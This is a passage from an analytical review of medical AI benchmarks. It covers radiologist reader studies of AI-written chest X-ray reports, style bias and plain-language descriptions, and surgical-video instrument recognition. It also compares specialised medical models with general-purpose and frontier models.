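AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a South Korean study that used this approach. Seven thoracic radiologists found 88.4% of a model's chest X-ray reports acceptable, and 89.2% of those written by radiologists, but the model's reports did worse under a stricter standard. Another study, *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical value* (2025), counted a report as acceptable only if the reader would endorse it without changes. This rule lets style affect the result again, because a reader might change a report just to shorten it.

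Readers can also judge how a report would affect care. Sellergren and colleagues had experts compare MedGemma's chest X-ray reports with the originals, and the experts judged that 81% would probably lead to the same or better clinical decisions. On reports from the same collection, even MAIRA-2, one of the strongest models, had a RadGraph score of only 34.6%. The two figures measure different things and come from different models, but a RadGraph score of 35% clearly does not mean that 65% of reports fail clinically.

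Having reviewers judge radiologists' own reports alongside the AI's provides a human baseline, as scoring a second expert does. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* describes MAIRA-X, a specialised system for which radiologists reviewed original and AI-written reports blind, on the same scale.

Removing the authors' names doesn't always make a comparison blind, because readers can still tell a 275-word report from a five-word one. The best design would be to rewrite the reports in a common style before showing them to readers. If the readers still preferred one system's reports, and the rewriting had preserved the findings, the preference would have to come from the content.

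### Two reader evaluations of Harrison.Rad 1

Outside groups have had radiologists evaluate Harrison.Rad 1, the predecessor of the model that took harrison.ai's simulated examination. A 2026 study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, led by Stanford thoracic radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong, compared chest X-ray reports from four models. The readers were radiologists at Stanford, Mass General Brigham and Seoul National University Hospital.

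According to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, every reader preferred Harrison.Rad 1, choosing it in 39.2% to 66.5% of cases. Gemini 2.5, the general-purpose model, came last with 5.7% to 9.4%. Random choice would have given each model about 25%. These are the company's figures. Hong's own summary, in the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI and Chest X-Rays*, gives only ranges across the four models. Depending on the model, 28% to 67% of reports were acceptable and 5% to 55% contained hallucinations.

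A reader's preference doesn't depend on overlap with a reference, so this result is evidence of more than a difference in style from the reference. One hospital's house style can't explain it either, because readers at three institutions in two countries agreed.

It is less clear that Gemini lost because of its content. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* gives these hallucination rates:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
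|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1 | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 10.8% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19.3% |
| MedRAX | 53.8% |

Gemini had the second-lowest hallucination rate, but readers chose its reports less often than those of MedRAX, which hallucinated about five times as much. Hong defines a hallucination as a mention of something that was not in the input, such as an earlier scan that never happened. Readers may forgive that more easily than a missed pneumonia, so they may have chosen Gemini less often because it missed or misread more, or because its reports did not sound like a radiologist's.

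GPT-4 Vision, an older general-purpose model, had a similar result in *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical value*. Readers ranked its report last in 73.6% of cases and a specialised model's report first in 60.0%, according to EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs*. The same two explanations apply to these rankings.

The 2025 Healthcare AI Challenge compared Harrison.Rad 1 with radiologists. Mass General Brigham's *Groundbreaking Healthcare AI Challenge Launches* says clinicians rate models' answers on an online platform, and only verified professionals can influence the rankings. At the American College of Radiology's 2025 meeting, 113 radiologists made 2,840 blind judgements of 117 chest X-ray reports, with the images in view. They accepted 65.4% of the reports produced using Harrison.Rad 1 and 79.6% of those by radiologists, according to the company's press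 release, *Harrison.ai's Foundation Model Achieves Breakthrough Results in Independent US Healthcare AI Challenge*. AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai highlights AI challenge results* describes the results as preliminary.

The participants accepted 65.4% of the model's reports, which looks better given that they also rejected a fifth of their radiologist colleagues' reports. According to the press release, participants could not reliably tell which reports came from AI. If that is right, style explains little of the 14-point gap between the model and the radiologists, and the model probably made more clinical errors.

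The size of that gap is uncertain because each report received about 24 judgements, and judgements of the same report are not independent. Assuming half the reports came from each source, the margin of error on the gap would be about 3 points if the judgements were independent and about 16 points if everyone who saw a given report agreed about it. The Challenge results also don't include a general-purpose model, so they can't show whether Harrison.Rad 1 is better than one.

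### Familiar style

Phadke and colleagues provide the best evidence that radiologists may favour a style they know. Besides the original radiologists' impressions and the general-purpose model's, their study included impressions from a specialised model, which the company Rad AI had fine-tuned on reports from the same cancer centre. Ten clinicians judged the impressions blind. The table shows how far each group's preference for the other two sources exceeded its preference for the general-purpose model, in percentage points:

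| Readers | Original radiologists | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists who wrote the originals | 48.5 | 39.5 |
| Three other radiologists | 28.7 | 30.0 |
| Three oncologists | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Both groups of radiologists rated the general-purpose model's impressions slightly more complete and much less concise, but no more likely to harm the patient. Half of the 150 written comments were mainly about the level of detail. The radiologists who had written the original impressions preferred them most strongly, perhaps because they favoured their own habits or recognised their own work.

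The oncologists, who use these summaries to treat patients, found the general-purpose model's impressions slightly clearer, though not more useful. Phadke and colleagues cite an earlier study of chest X-rays with a similar split. Referring physicians considered GPT-4's impressions more coherent and less harmful than those written by radiologists, while radiologists rated GPT-4's worse on every measure.

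The study had only three oncologists, so it could have missed a real preference. Readers from the same profession also agreed little about correctness or clinical usefulness. Several of the researchers work for Rad AI, but any resulting bias would favour the specialised model, so it doesn't explain why the oncologists showed no preference.

The task in this study was to summarise findings, so the results can't show whether Gemini misread the X-rays in Hong's comparison. They do show that radiologists can strongly prefer one source without considering the other more dangerous. Hong's readers were also radiologists, so a familiar style may explain part of their preference for Harrison.Rad 1.

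Style probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Harrison.Rad 1 hallucinated about half as often as Gemini, and its successor was better than the frontier models at classifying X-rays as normal or abnormal, a task in which writing style plays almost no part. A good way to measure the influence of style would be to rewrite both models' reports in one style and ask Hong's readers to choose again.

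### Writing for patients

When the reader is a patient, the expert style itself becomes a disadvantage. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MEDLAYXPLAIN*, tested 33 models on describing medical images in plain language. They ranked the models with MedLayEval, a small model they had trained to score descriptions for accuracy, completeness and readability:

| Model | Type | Overall | Factual correctness | Readability |
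|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 70.6 | 62.0 | 69.6 |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 67.2 | 59.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 60.6 | 53.7 | 57.7 |
| Lingshu-32B | Medical | 53.4 | 50.4 | 39.0 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | General | 43.4 | 38.5 | 38.3 |

Lingshu-32B was about three points behind GPT-5.5 on factual correctness but almost 19 points behind on readability. It ranked in the lower half of the 33 models for readability, as did every other medical model except MedGemma 27B, which came second. Medical training therefore doesn't have to make a model's language harder to follow.

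Reference-based metrics ranked the models very differently from MedLayEval. InternVL3.5-2B had the highest BLEU and ROUGE-L scores, although MedLayEval placed it last among the general-purpose models. Jang and colleagues attribute its high scores to its copying of expert terms. The highest GREEN score, 28.7, went to a Qwen model in the upper half of the MedLayEval ranking, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 18.5. The researchers conclude that GREEN penalises plain language. GREEN may also have been less accurate on this collection, because its developers designed it for chest X-ray reports and over 98% of the collection consists of pathology, MRI and CT images.

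MedLayEval's ranking also calls for some caution, because MedLayEval was trained to imitate scores from Qwen3.5-27B, one of the 33 models in the test. This doesn't seem to have helped Qwen3.5-27B, which scored only 47.2, but a ranking by human readers would be more convincing.

A language model wrote the benchmark's own plain-language descriptions from expert captions. Lay readers rated a sample of them 4.73 out of 5 for clarity, and radiologists rated the sample 4.02 for factual correctness. A patient can find a description clear without noticing that it is inaccurate, so lay readers' ratings can't replace an expert's check of the facts.

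### When style affects care

Removing style from a score makes sense only if the style has no effect on patients. A report might list wear in the spine, an old fracture and a slightly enlarged heart before it mentions a collapsed lung. Even if every finding is correct, an emergency doctor who reads only the first lines may act too late. If a report adds "cannot be excluded" to every diagnosis, the doctor can't tell which possibilities deserve a further test.

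Li and colleagues note that failure to communicate results clearly is one of the three most common grounds for malpractice suits against radiologists. They argue that excessive hedging and an unusual order of sections can hinder clinical decisions even when a report is factually complete. Correcting poor style also takes time, and Hong told RSNA that revising a draft can be at least as burdensome as writing the report from scratch.

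A benchmark can account for this by scoring style separately from findings. Harrison.ai is developing a framework, described in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, that rates reports on six qualities. Two concern style, namely coherence (clarity and consistency) and conformity with the institution's expectations. Scoring these two separately is sensible because a report can follow the house style and still be confusing.

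The framework combines six ratings into a weighted sum, but the separate ratings are more useful for comparing a specialised model with a general-purpose one. Conformity is often the easiest quality to improve, with sample reports or light fine-tuning, so a low conformity rating is a weak reason to reject a model that reads images better.

There is less evidence on how often style changes what doctors do. The radiologists in Phadke and colleagues' study disliked long impressions but did not rate them as more harmful. However, they read finished texts outside the clinic, without the usual time pressure. A stronger experiment would, under realistic conditions, give doctors two versions of a report with identical findings and record how quickly they spotted the urgent finding and what they decided to do.

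## Results on tasks with fixed labels

In tasks with fixed labels, a system might name an instrument from a list, draw a box or give a score from 0 to 2. Writing like a radiologist doesn't help with these tasks, so prose style can't explain any advantage a specialised model has over a general-purpose one. Many of the tasks use surgical video, and a system may have to identify and locate the instruments in view, recognise the phase of the operation or rate how safely the surgeon is working.

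### Naming instruments in neurosurgery

Skobelev and colleagues work at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, the Surgical Data Science Collective (a non-profit that pools videos of operations) and a children's hospital. They used 67,634 frames from 66 operations in which surgeons reached the base of the skull through the nose. Ten surgeons in the US, France and Spain donated the videos. Three annotators without clinical experience studied written descriptions and example images, then labelled 31 categories of instruments and materials. A senior annotator and then members of the Collective reviewed the labels, and fewer than 10% of frames needed correction.

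The researchers used 53 operations for training and the other 13, which had 20,016 frames, for testing. An answer counted as correct only if it named every instrument in the frame and no others.

| System | Training on these videos | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-m (26 million parameters) | Instrument names and boxes | 54.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, choosing from the list | Instrument names | 51.1% |
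| Gemma 3 27B, writing the names | Instrument names | 47.6% |
| ResNet-50 (24 million parameters) | Instrument names | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | None | 14.5% |
| Most common answer | – | 13.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 9.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | None | 6.4% |

Of 19 open models tested zero-shot, only Qwen3-VL-235B beat the majority-class baseline on the 13 test operations. But the researchers had not trained these models on any of the videos, so all 66 operations are a fair test for them. On the full set, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 16.3% and a smaller Qwen model scored 14.6%, against a baseline of 12.1%, but both scores are far too low to be useful.

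People find the task much easier. Chicago Booth's *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room* describes non-experts as identifying the instruments almost perfectly. The evidence is that reviewers corrected few of the annotators' labels, but they could see those labels as they reviewed and may have missed some errors. The annotators also had more help than the models, whose prompt named the instruments but included no descriptions or pictures. Adding the annotators' example images to the prompt would make the zero-shot comparison with people fairer.

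### What the small detector's lead means

YOLO learned from boxes that showed where each instrument was, while Gemma learned only from the names of the instruments in the frame. To find out how much the boxes mattered, Skobelev and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an older image classifier about the size of YOLO, on the names alone. It scored 39.6%, 15 points below YOLO and 11 points below the fine-tuned Gemma.

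With the same labels, the large general-purpose model did better than the small classifier, so YOLO's lead over Gemma isn't evidence that small models are inherently better at recognising instruments. The boxes probably explain part of that lead, although YOLO and ResNet-50 also differ in design and training. ResNet-50 still scored far higher than every zero-shot model, which shows how much the labelled examples helped.

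The choice of cut-off may also have worsened Gemma's results. The fine-tuned model gave each instrument a probability and reported those above 0.5, but it found only 5% of the surgical knives. Yet when a random frame with a knife was compared with a random frame without one, Gemma gave the frame with the knife a higher probability 94% of the time. With a lower cut-off for knives, chosen on the training operations, it would probably have found many more of them.

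YOLO's lead of less than four points is also statistically weak. The published margin of error on its score is about 0.7 points, but this assumes that all 20,016 frames are independent. They come from 13 operations, with about 1,540 frames each. Even if results within an operation had a correlation of only 0.1, the frames would carry as much information as about 129 independent ones, and the margin would be about 9 points. The margin on the difference between the two models could be smaller because both were tested on the same frames, but 13 operations are too few to tell which model is better when the difference is this small.

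Skobelev and colleagues also tested whether more trainable parameters would help Gemma. Going from 4.7 million to 2.4 billion raised its accuracy on the training frames from 36% to 99%, but its accuracy on new operations stayed below 40%. They conclude that scale alone can't solve the problem. However, these runs made only three passes through the training data. The largest configuration reached 51.1% on new operations after ten passes, so more computation did help.

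The argument that surgical AI needs more varied data has better support. One suction instrument, the aspirating dissector, appeared in 88 training frames and 2,319 test frames (12% of the test set). The fine-tuned Gemma never identified it, so it could not label any of those test frames correctly.

### Gallbladder operations and frontier models

To check whether their findings held outside neurosurgery, the researchers repeated the experiment on CholecT50, a public set of 50 gallbladder removals with six kinds of instrument. Using public videos also let them test frontier models, because they could not send the Collective's private videos to the makers of those models. They trained on 40 videos and tested on 19,923 frames from the other ten:

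| System | Training on these videos | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Instrument names | 83.0% |
| YOLOv12-m | Instrument names and boxes | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 52.4% |
| Most common answer | – | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 6.9% |

In this experiment the fine-tuned Gemma beat YOLO, and a version with more trainable parameters reached 85.1%. Together, the two experiments do not clearly show whether a small detector or a large general-purpose model is better once both have trained on the task.

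The replication also shows that the open models in the first experiment are a poor guide to how frontier models perform. Without fine-tuning on the task, Gemini 3 Flash scored 62 points higher than Gemma and came within about 12 points of YOLO. It might also have done much better than the open models on the neurosurgical videos, though those videos show many more kinds of instrument. CholecT50 is public, so Gemini may have seen it during training.

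The frontier models differed from each other by up to 38 points, far more than Gemini differed from the fine-tuned systems. If the benchmark had included only GPT-5.4, frontier models would have appeared unable to do the task at all.

### Names that don't match the list

Fixed labels remove differences in prose style, but a system can still lose points for reference-style mismatch if it recognises something and uses the wrong name for it. A detector can't make this mistake through spelling or synonyms, because it can only output names from its list.

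Skobelev and colleagues required exact names and discarded any answer that contained a name not on the list, even if its other names were correct. "Backbiting Rongeur" failed because the list had a small "r" in "rongeur", and "Scissors" failed because the list had "Scissor". The paper prints eight rejected answers from the model with the most failures, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters. Three failed only because of spelling, capitals or a misplaced bracket. The other five contained invented instruments, such as "Stirrup Curtain".

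The share of rejected answers ranged from 0.8% to 41.7%. Each rejected answer could have added at most one correct frame, so the rule lowered a model's score by no more points than its rejection rate. For Gemma 3 27B, that is at most 0.8 points, too few to explain its score of 9.8%. The small Qwen model may have lost much more. On the gallbladder videos, counting GPT-5.4's rejected answers would show whether it failed to recognise the instruments or just wrote their names differently.

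A model can also choose a valid name that belongs to a similar instrument. The neurosurgical list includes "Suction", "Suction Coagulator", "Suction microdebrider" and "Aspirating dissector". Tested zero-shot, Qwen3-VL-8B reported an aspirating dissector in 20,218 frames, although only 2,407 contained one, and it missed ordinary suction in more than 60% of the frames that contained it. It may often have recognised a suction device and picked the wrong name, as a person who had never seen the list could easily do.

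Designers can measure the effect by scoring the answers twice, first with exact names and then after correcting spelling and accepting synonyms. A third score could treat closely related instruments as one category. If a frontier model matches a detector only on the third score, it can recognise the instruments but hasn't learned the hospital's names for them. A few labelled pictures in the prompt might fix that. In some uses the difference between two suction devices matters, so the stricter score is the right one.

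### Locating instruments

*Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* offers a more even comparison than the one between YOLO and Gemma, because both kinds of model trained on the same boxes. One was Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. The other was Grounding DINO, a detector that its makers had trained on everyday photographs and that accepts the names of objects as text. The researchers fine-tuned both on 2,324 frames from robotic prostate operations and tested them on 1,125 frames with 2,861 instruments:

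| Error after fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Missed instrument | 329 | 351 |
| Good box, wrong name | 249 | 299 |
| Right name, poor box | 140 | 56 |
| Box around background | 133 | 49 |
| Second box for the same instrument | 0 | 79 |

Qwen was somewhat better at naming instruments, and the detector was much better at placing boxes. The same difference appeared before fine-tuning. Two other general-purpose models, LLaVA and InternVL, still placed most of their boxes badly after fine-tuning, so the result depends on the specific model as well as on whether it is general-purpose or specialised.

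Frontier models vary even more in how well they locate instruments. *From Presence Labels to Bounding Boxes* (Hamdy, Abdel-Ghani and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on 1,000 frames from Cholec80, another public set of gallbladder operations. Two people independently drew boxes around the instruments, and a surgeon reviewed one person's boxes to make the reference set. The models received each frame with its neighbouring frames, descriptions of the instruments and the dataset's existing labels, which list the instruments present at each moment. The models could add or remove at most one instrument when using that list.

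| | Naming (F1) | Average overlap with the reference boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 94.2 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.7 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.8 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 90.7 | 0.29 |
| Existing labels | 89.8 | – |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88.7 | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.2 | 0.18 |

Overlap here means intersection over union. The naming scores are a poor measure of the models, because copying the existing labels would already score 89.8. The boxes are a better test because the labels contain no positions. Gemini came close to the agreement between two people. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overlap rose to 0.78 when the researchers had it work in steps, first listing and counting the instruments, then drawing the boxes and finally adjusting them.

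Claude and Grok did far worse, possibly in part because of another formatting problem. The researchers asked for the vertical coordinate before the horizontal one, which is the order Google uses for Gemini. A model that defaults to the opposite order could find an instrument and still put its box in the wrong place. Swapping the coordinates in Claude's and Grok's answers and rescoring them would be an easy way to check.

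### Phases, safety and skill

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How to "train" a surgeon?*, cover a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, SurgKnowBench, combines 11 public datasets from seven kinds of operation into 376,602 questions. They tested 17 models zero-shot:

| Task | Measure | Best model | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming instruments | Macro F1 | 26.1 | 13.5 |
| Locating instruments | F1 | 22.7 | 0 |
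| Naming instrument, action and target together | Macro F1 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Recognising the phase | Accuracy | 24.8% | 29.9% |
| Recognising actions | Macro F1 | 27.1 | 17.6 |
| Rating safety | Accuracy | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Rating safety | Kappa | 0.08 | 0 |
| Rating skill | Average error on a five-point scale | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Rating skill | Kappa | 0.14 | 0 |

The safety task concerns the "critical view of safety", three conditions that a surgeon should establish during gallbladder removal before clipping and cutting the gallbladder's duct and artery. They are meant to prevent injury to the bile duct. Clinicians scored each condition from 0 to 2 in 96 video segments. Three models tied for the highest accuracy, 71.2%, the same as always giving the most common rating.

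One of the three models, InternVL2.5-8B, repeated the most common rating for each condition whatever the images showed. Zhang and colleagues call this majority collapse. It can be detected with kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 0 when one rater always gives the same answer, because the observed agreement then equals the agreement expected by chance.

Other models erred in the opposite direction. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, often rated a condition as achieved when the clinicians had given it a low score, which could encourage a surgeon to cut too early. Its accuracy was 9.4%, below the 32.8% for random answers. InternVL's accuracy was 62 points higher, but Lingshu's kappa was also almost exactly 0, so neither model could tell safe cases from unsafe ones.

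Macro F1 also limits the reward for repeating a common answer, because it gives each label equal weight. On the action task, always giving the most common answer is exactly right in 77.3% of frames, while GPT-4o mini is exactly right in 24.9%. But GPT-4o mini has the higher macro F1, 27.1 compared with 17.6, because the constant answer never identifies the rarer actions.

Some of the low scores may come from task design. The models had to recognise the phase of an operation from a single frame, which is hard if two phases look alike. They rated a surgeon's skill from at most 16 frames, although qualities such as efficiency and two-handed coordination are easier to judge from movement. The reference ratings came from two students, and the original dataset includes no figure for how well they agreed, so it is unclear how high a kappa a good system could reach.

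Trained systems recognise surgical phases much better than zero-shot models do. Zhang and colleagues cite a trained system with 92.3% accuracy on Cholec80. Their best zero-shot model scored 40.1%, and always giving the most common answer would score 37.4%. The test conditions differed, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 52 points.

However, SurgKnowBench does not test frontier models. Its only proprietary models are GPT-4o mini, from 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5, both small and inexpensive. On its CholecT50 frames, Gemma 3 27B was only four points behind the best model at naming instruments. In Skobelev and colleagues' test on the same dataset, Gemma was 62 points behind Gemini 3 Flash. The two tests use different metrics, but current frontier models would probably score much higher than any of the 17 models in SurgKnowBench, at least at naming instruments.

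### Whether medical training helps with surgery

MedGemma scored 6.4% on the neurosurgical test operations, while Gemma 3, the model it came from, scored 9.8%. On the other 53 operations, which neither had trained on, the two were almost level at 5.4% and 5.6%. The difference may therefore reflect the particular test operations more than a loss of ability. But MedGemma was also worse than Gemma at naming instruments on four of five datasets in SurgKnowBench, though it was better at recognising actions. At the least, its medical training brought no general advantage in surgery.

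*SurgNarrator* (2026) reports a test in which models ranked video frames by how likely they were to contain each surgical instrument. Averaged over three datasets, CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and MedSigLIP, a medical one, both scored 25.2 out of 100. SurgNarrator, which its developers trained on surgical video but not on the test's labels, scored 50.5. One likely reason MedSigLIP did no better than CLIP is that training on X-rays and pathology slides teaches a model little about surgical instruments.

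Training a model on surgical data doesn't guarantee better answers to questions either. Shin and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning on the SurgCheck questions, the surgical model EndoChat answered 18.2% correctly and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL answered 28.1% correctly. Their main concern was whether such models use the image at all.

### Combining the two kinds of system

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether tools could make up for a lack of surgical training. In their SurgAgentGym environment, a model can call one tool that outlines regions of the image and another that searches a library of surgical textbooks, guidelines, tutorial videos and case records. They ran 16 of the models on 952 difficult cases.

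The clearest evidence on the effect of tools comes from five models run with and without them, using nearly the same prompt. With tools, all five were better at naming instruments, by 1.4 to 9.7 points, and at recognising actions, by 4.6 to 26.2 points. Phase recognition improved by up to 3.7 points, and four of the five models placed bounding boxes more accurately. Ratings of safety and skill improved for some models and got worse for others.

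These gains are probably inflated. The researchers selected the cases because open models failed on them without tools, so almost any change in the set-up was likely to raise those models' scores. In the main experiment, all 14 open models improved at recognising actions, but the two proprietary models, whose failures played no part in the selection, lost 17.7 and 7.6 points. The outlining tool returned nothing usable for those two models in at least 90% of the action cases. Repeating the comparison on randomly chosen cases would remove the selection bias.

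Chicago Booth suggests a different combination, in which a general-purpose model coordinates the work and passes tasks such as identifying instruments to small specialised models. SurgAgentGym doesn't test this, because neither of its tools can identify an instrument. A direct test would be to give Gemini 3 Flash the YOLO detector's output on CholecT50 and check whether the combination beats the detector's own 81.4%.

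A frontier model can also produce the training data for a small detector. Hamdy and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to draw 285,977 boxes on all 184,498 labelled frames of Cholec80 for $14,907. They estimate that one person would have needed 745 to 1,211 hours. They then trained a small YOLO model on these boxes and tested it on two instruments in CholecSeg8k, a dataset with separate human annotations. It scored 0.833 out of 1 for detection, compared with 0.623 when trained on CholecSeg8k's own, smaller training set. Using both sets raised the score to 0.866. The method still relied on existing human labels of which instruments were present in the Cholec80 videos.

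## Results on image questions, diagnoses and written reports

Outside surgery, most multimodal benchmarks use still images and scans. Hu, Tang and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (*Sage-Med*, 2026) ran an unusually broad comparison of this kind, testing 77 existing models and their own new medical model, Sage-Med, on 61 public benchmarks and 13 private ones from 14 hospitals and other institutions.

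### Image questions

The researchers compared the average scores of 22 existing medical models and 29 general-purpose models on 45 of the public benchmarks. The medical models scored lower on 43. They were furthest behind on questions that need a lot of knowledge, such as college-level ones about medical figures (42.7% against 57.1%), and closest on chest X-ray reports (49.2% against 52.2%).

Group averages depend on which models each group includes, but the strongest models show the same pattern. Hulu-Med-235B, the best of the existing medical models, averaged 59.8% on the 45 benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 71.5% and scored lower than Hulu-Med on only seven of them.

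Sage-Med came much closer to GPT-6.2 Sol on image questions, and beat it on some:

| Task | Sage-Med | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Five broad sets of image questions | 80.1% | 76.8% |
| Two sets of college-level questions with figures | 69.5% | 86.2% |
| Questions about several images at once (MedFrameQA) | 65.5% | 62.8% |
| Changes between two chest X-rays (TemMed-Bench) | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Locating targets in a series of images (MedSG-Bench) | 30.7% | 64.3% |
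| Private tasks from hospitals not used in training | 57.7% | 51.2% |

On MedSG-Bench, GPT-6.2 Sol located findings correctly more than twice as often as the other model, although the paper's introduction describes the two as comparable at this task. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the reference is at least one half. GPT-6.2 Sol also has the higher average over the eight benchmarks in the first three rows, 77.4% to 75.6%, because its advantage on the college-level questions outweighs its deficits on the others.

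This is partly because size and reasoning help more with knowledge than with looking at images. Across ten model families, the largest member beat the smallest by 9.9 points on text questions but only 4.3 on image questions. General-purpose models that reason before answering did far better than the others on the college-level questions, but the two groups were almost level, at 48.1% and 47.6%, on 22 benchmarks that mainly test perception.

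Specialised models do especially well on a few popular datasets. ClinFusion and Lingshu, two families of medical models from Alibaba, scored 14.8 points above the average of all models on VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA. Their lead was only 4.5 points on 15 benchmarks that each cover one kind of image or body region. Hu and colleagues attribute such patterns to the models' training data, which is rich in radiology and pathology questions. Scores on the three popular datasets may therefore overstate how well these models would do on other images. Sellergren and colleagues also removed PathVQA from MedGemma's training data because of concerns about its quality.

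This affects how to read ClinFusion's results. Yuan and colleagues report that it beat Gemini 3 Flash on six of eight sets of questions about two-dimensional images. Three of the six are the popular datasets, and a fourth is OmniMedVQA, where the contamination study found signs of exposure in every current model it tested. Gemini still led on MedXpertQA, which requires more medical reasoning. ClinFusion did better on scans, including the abdominal ones mentioned earlier.

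Hu and colleagues compare Sage-Med with a wider set of the newest frontier models only on the 15 single-topic benchmarks. Sage-Med averaged 59.8%, ahead of GPT-5.4 (54.3%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (53.0%). The paper does not list GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon among the models that Sage-Med beat on this average, so these three presumably scored higher.

### The private hospital tasks

The private benchmarks are the best evidence in this comparison that specialisation helps, because their cases are unlikely to be in either kind of model's training data. The researchers excluded every institution in the main private comparison from Sage-Med's training data. Sage-Med averaged 57.7% over eleven scores on nine tasks, 6.5 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol, and no other model averaged more than 43%.

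Two of the nine tasks account for at least 73% of Sage-Med's total lead over GPT-6.2 Sol. In one, Sage-Med classified ear diseases correctly in 41.4% of images, compared with 23.0% for GPT-6.2 Sol. In the other, which involves marking where a surgeon is focusing in a video frame, it led by at least 13 points on both measures. Its average lead on the remaining seven tasks is no more than about 2.4 points.

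Some of the tests are also small. The one for classifying brain tumours probably has 70 cases, since all its published scores are multiples of one seventieth. Sage-Med's developers ran the comparison themselves, and an outside group would have to repeat it to show that the advantage holds in other hospitals.

Earlier medical models did worse than Sage-Med on these tasks. When the models had to find pneumonia on a chest X-ray and draw a box around it, neither Hulu-Med nor ClinFusion placed more than 30.4% of boxes acceptably. The figure was 52.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 56.5% for Qwen3.5-35B (an open general-purpose model) and 61.4% for Sage-Med.

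### From single questions to whole cases

A diagnosis usually takes several steps, and a system that answers most questions correctly can still get many cases wrong. In LiveClin, one of the public benchmarks in the comparison by Hu and colleagues, the questions cover each patient's care from assessment to follow-up, and a case counts as correct only if every answer is right. Sage-Med answered 84.8% of the questions correctly but got only 47.5% of the cases entirely right. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper frontier model, scored 83.2% on questions and 41.2% on cases.

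Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed *MedBench v5* to find where models' reasoning goes wrong. The benchmark has 63 tasks covering text, images and agents. It can disrupt a case by leaving out key evidence, adding a statement that contradicts the rest of the file, or holding back test results until later in the conversation. For example, a patient's file might contain negative hepatitis markers and an inserted sentence saying that a hepatitis B test was positive. A good system would notice the conflict and suggest repeating the test.

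The researchers then check five steps separately: noticing missing information, asking for it, detecting contradictions, updating the diagnosis and basing the conclusion on evidence. In their experiments on frontier models, high task scores did not guarantee stable reasoning. The disruptions mainly affected how well the models detected contradictions and updated diagnoses, but the final answer could still look well supported. These results describe how models fail and do not show which kind of model is better, but they are a reason not to treat a high score on complete, single-turn questions as evidence of safe diagnosis.

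### Medical training on the same base model

The cleanest evidence on the effect of medical training is still the comparison between MedGemma and Gemma 3. On the chest X-rays described earlier, MedGemma gained 15 to 18 points. Sellergren and colleagues found even larger gains on some other images:

| Test | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
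| Eye disease on retina photographs | 64.9% | 14.4% | 75.3% | 20.3% | 27.7% |
| Pathology, multiple choice | 69.8% | 37.1% | 71.6% | 42.2% | 42.7% |
| Skin conditions, multiple choice | 71.8% | 52.5% | 71.7% | 66.9% | 81.0% |
| Difficult questions with images (MedXpertQA) | 24.4% | 22.3% | 33.0% | 29.8% | 58.9% |

The first three tests use held-out images from collections that also supplied training data. The fourth covers medicine more generally and uses a source that was not used to train MedGemma. On that test, medical training added only two to three points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far higher.

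Other developers have also improved a general model through medical training. Sage-Med scored 58.3% on 31 public image benchmarks, six points more than Intern-S2-Preview, the general scientific model it was built on. ClinFusion-32B averaged 57.3% on the public benchmarks used to test both it and its base, Qwen3-VL-32B, which averaged 53.9%. But Qwen3.5-35B, a newer general-purpose model, averaged 58.2% on nearly the same set. Hu and colleagues conclude that medical training brings smaller gains than one new generation of general models. A hospital that adopts a medical model may therefore have to replace the underlying general model every year or so to keep the advantage.

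Two studies appear to contradict MedGemma's gains. The first, *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (Xue, Quadri and colleagues, 2026), tested six models on previously unpublished photographs of 20 real wounds. For each wound, the models answered twelve questions on subjects such as its cause, infection risk and the right dressing. A panel of wound specialists supplied the reference answers.

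| Model | Correct answers out of 240 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 72.5% |
| Claude | 62.1% |
| Hulu-Med | 40.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.8% |
| MedGemma 4B | 25.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 17.5% |

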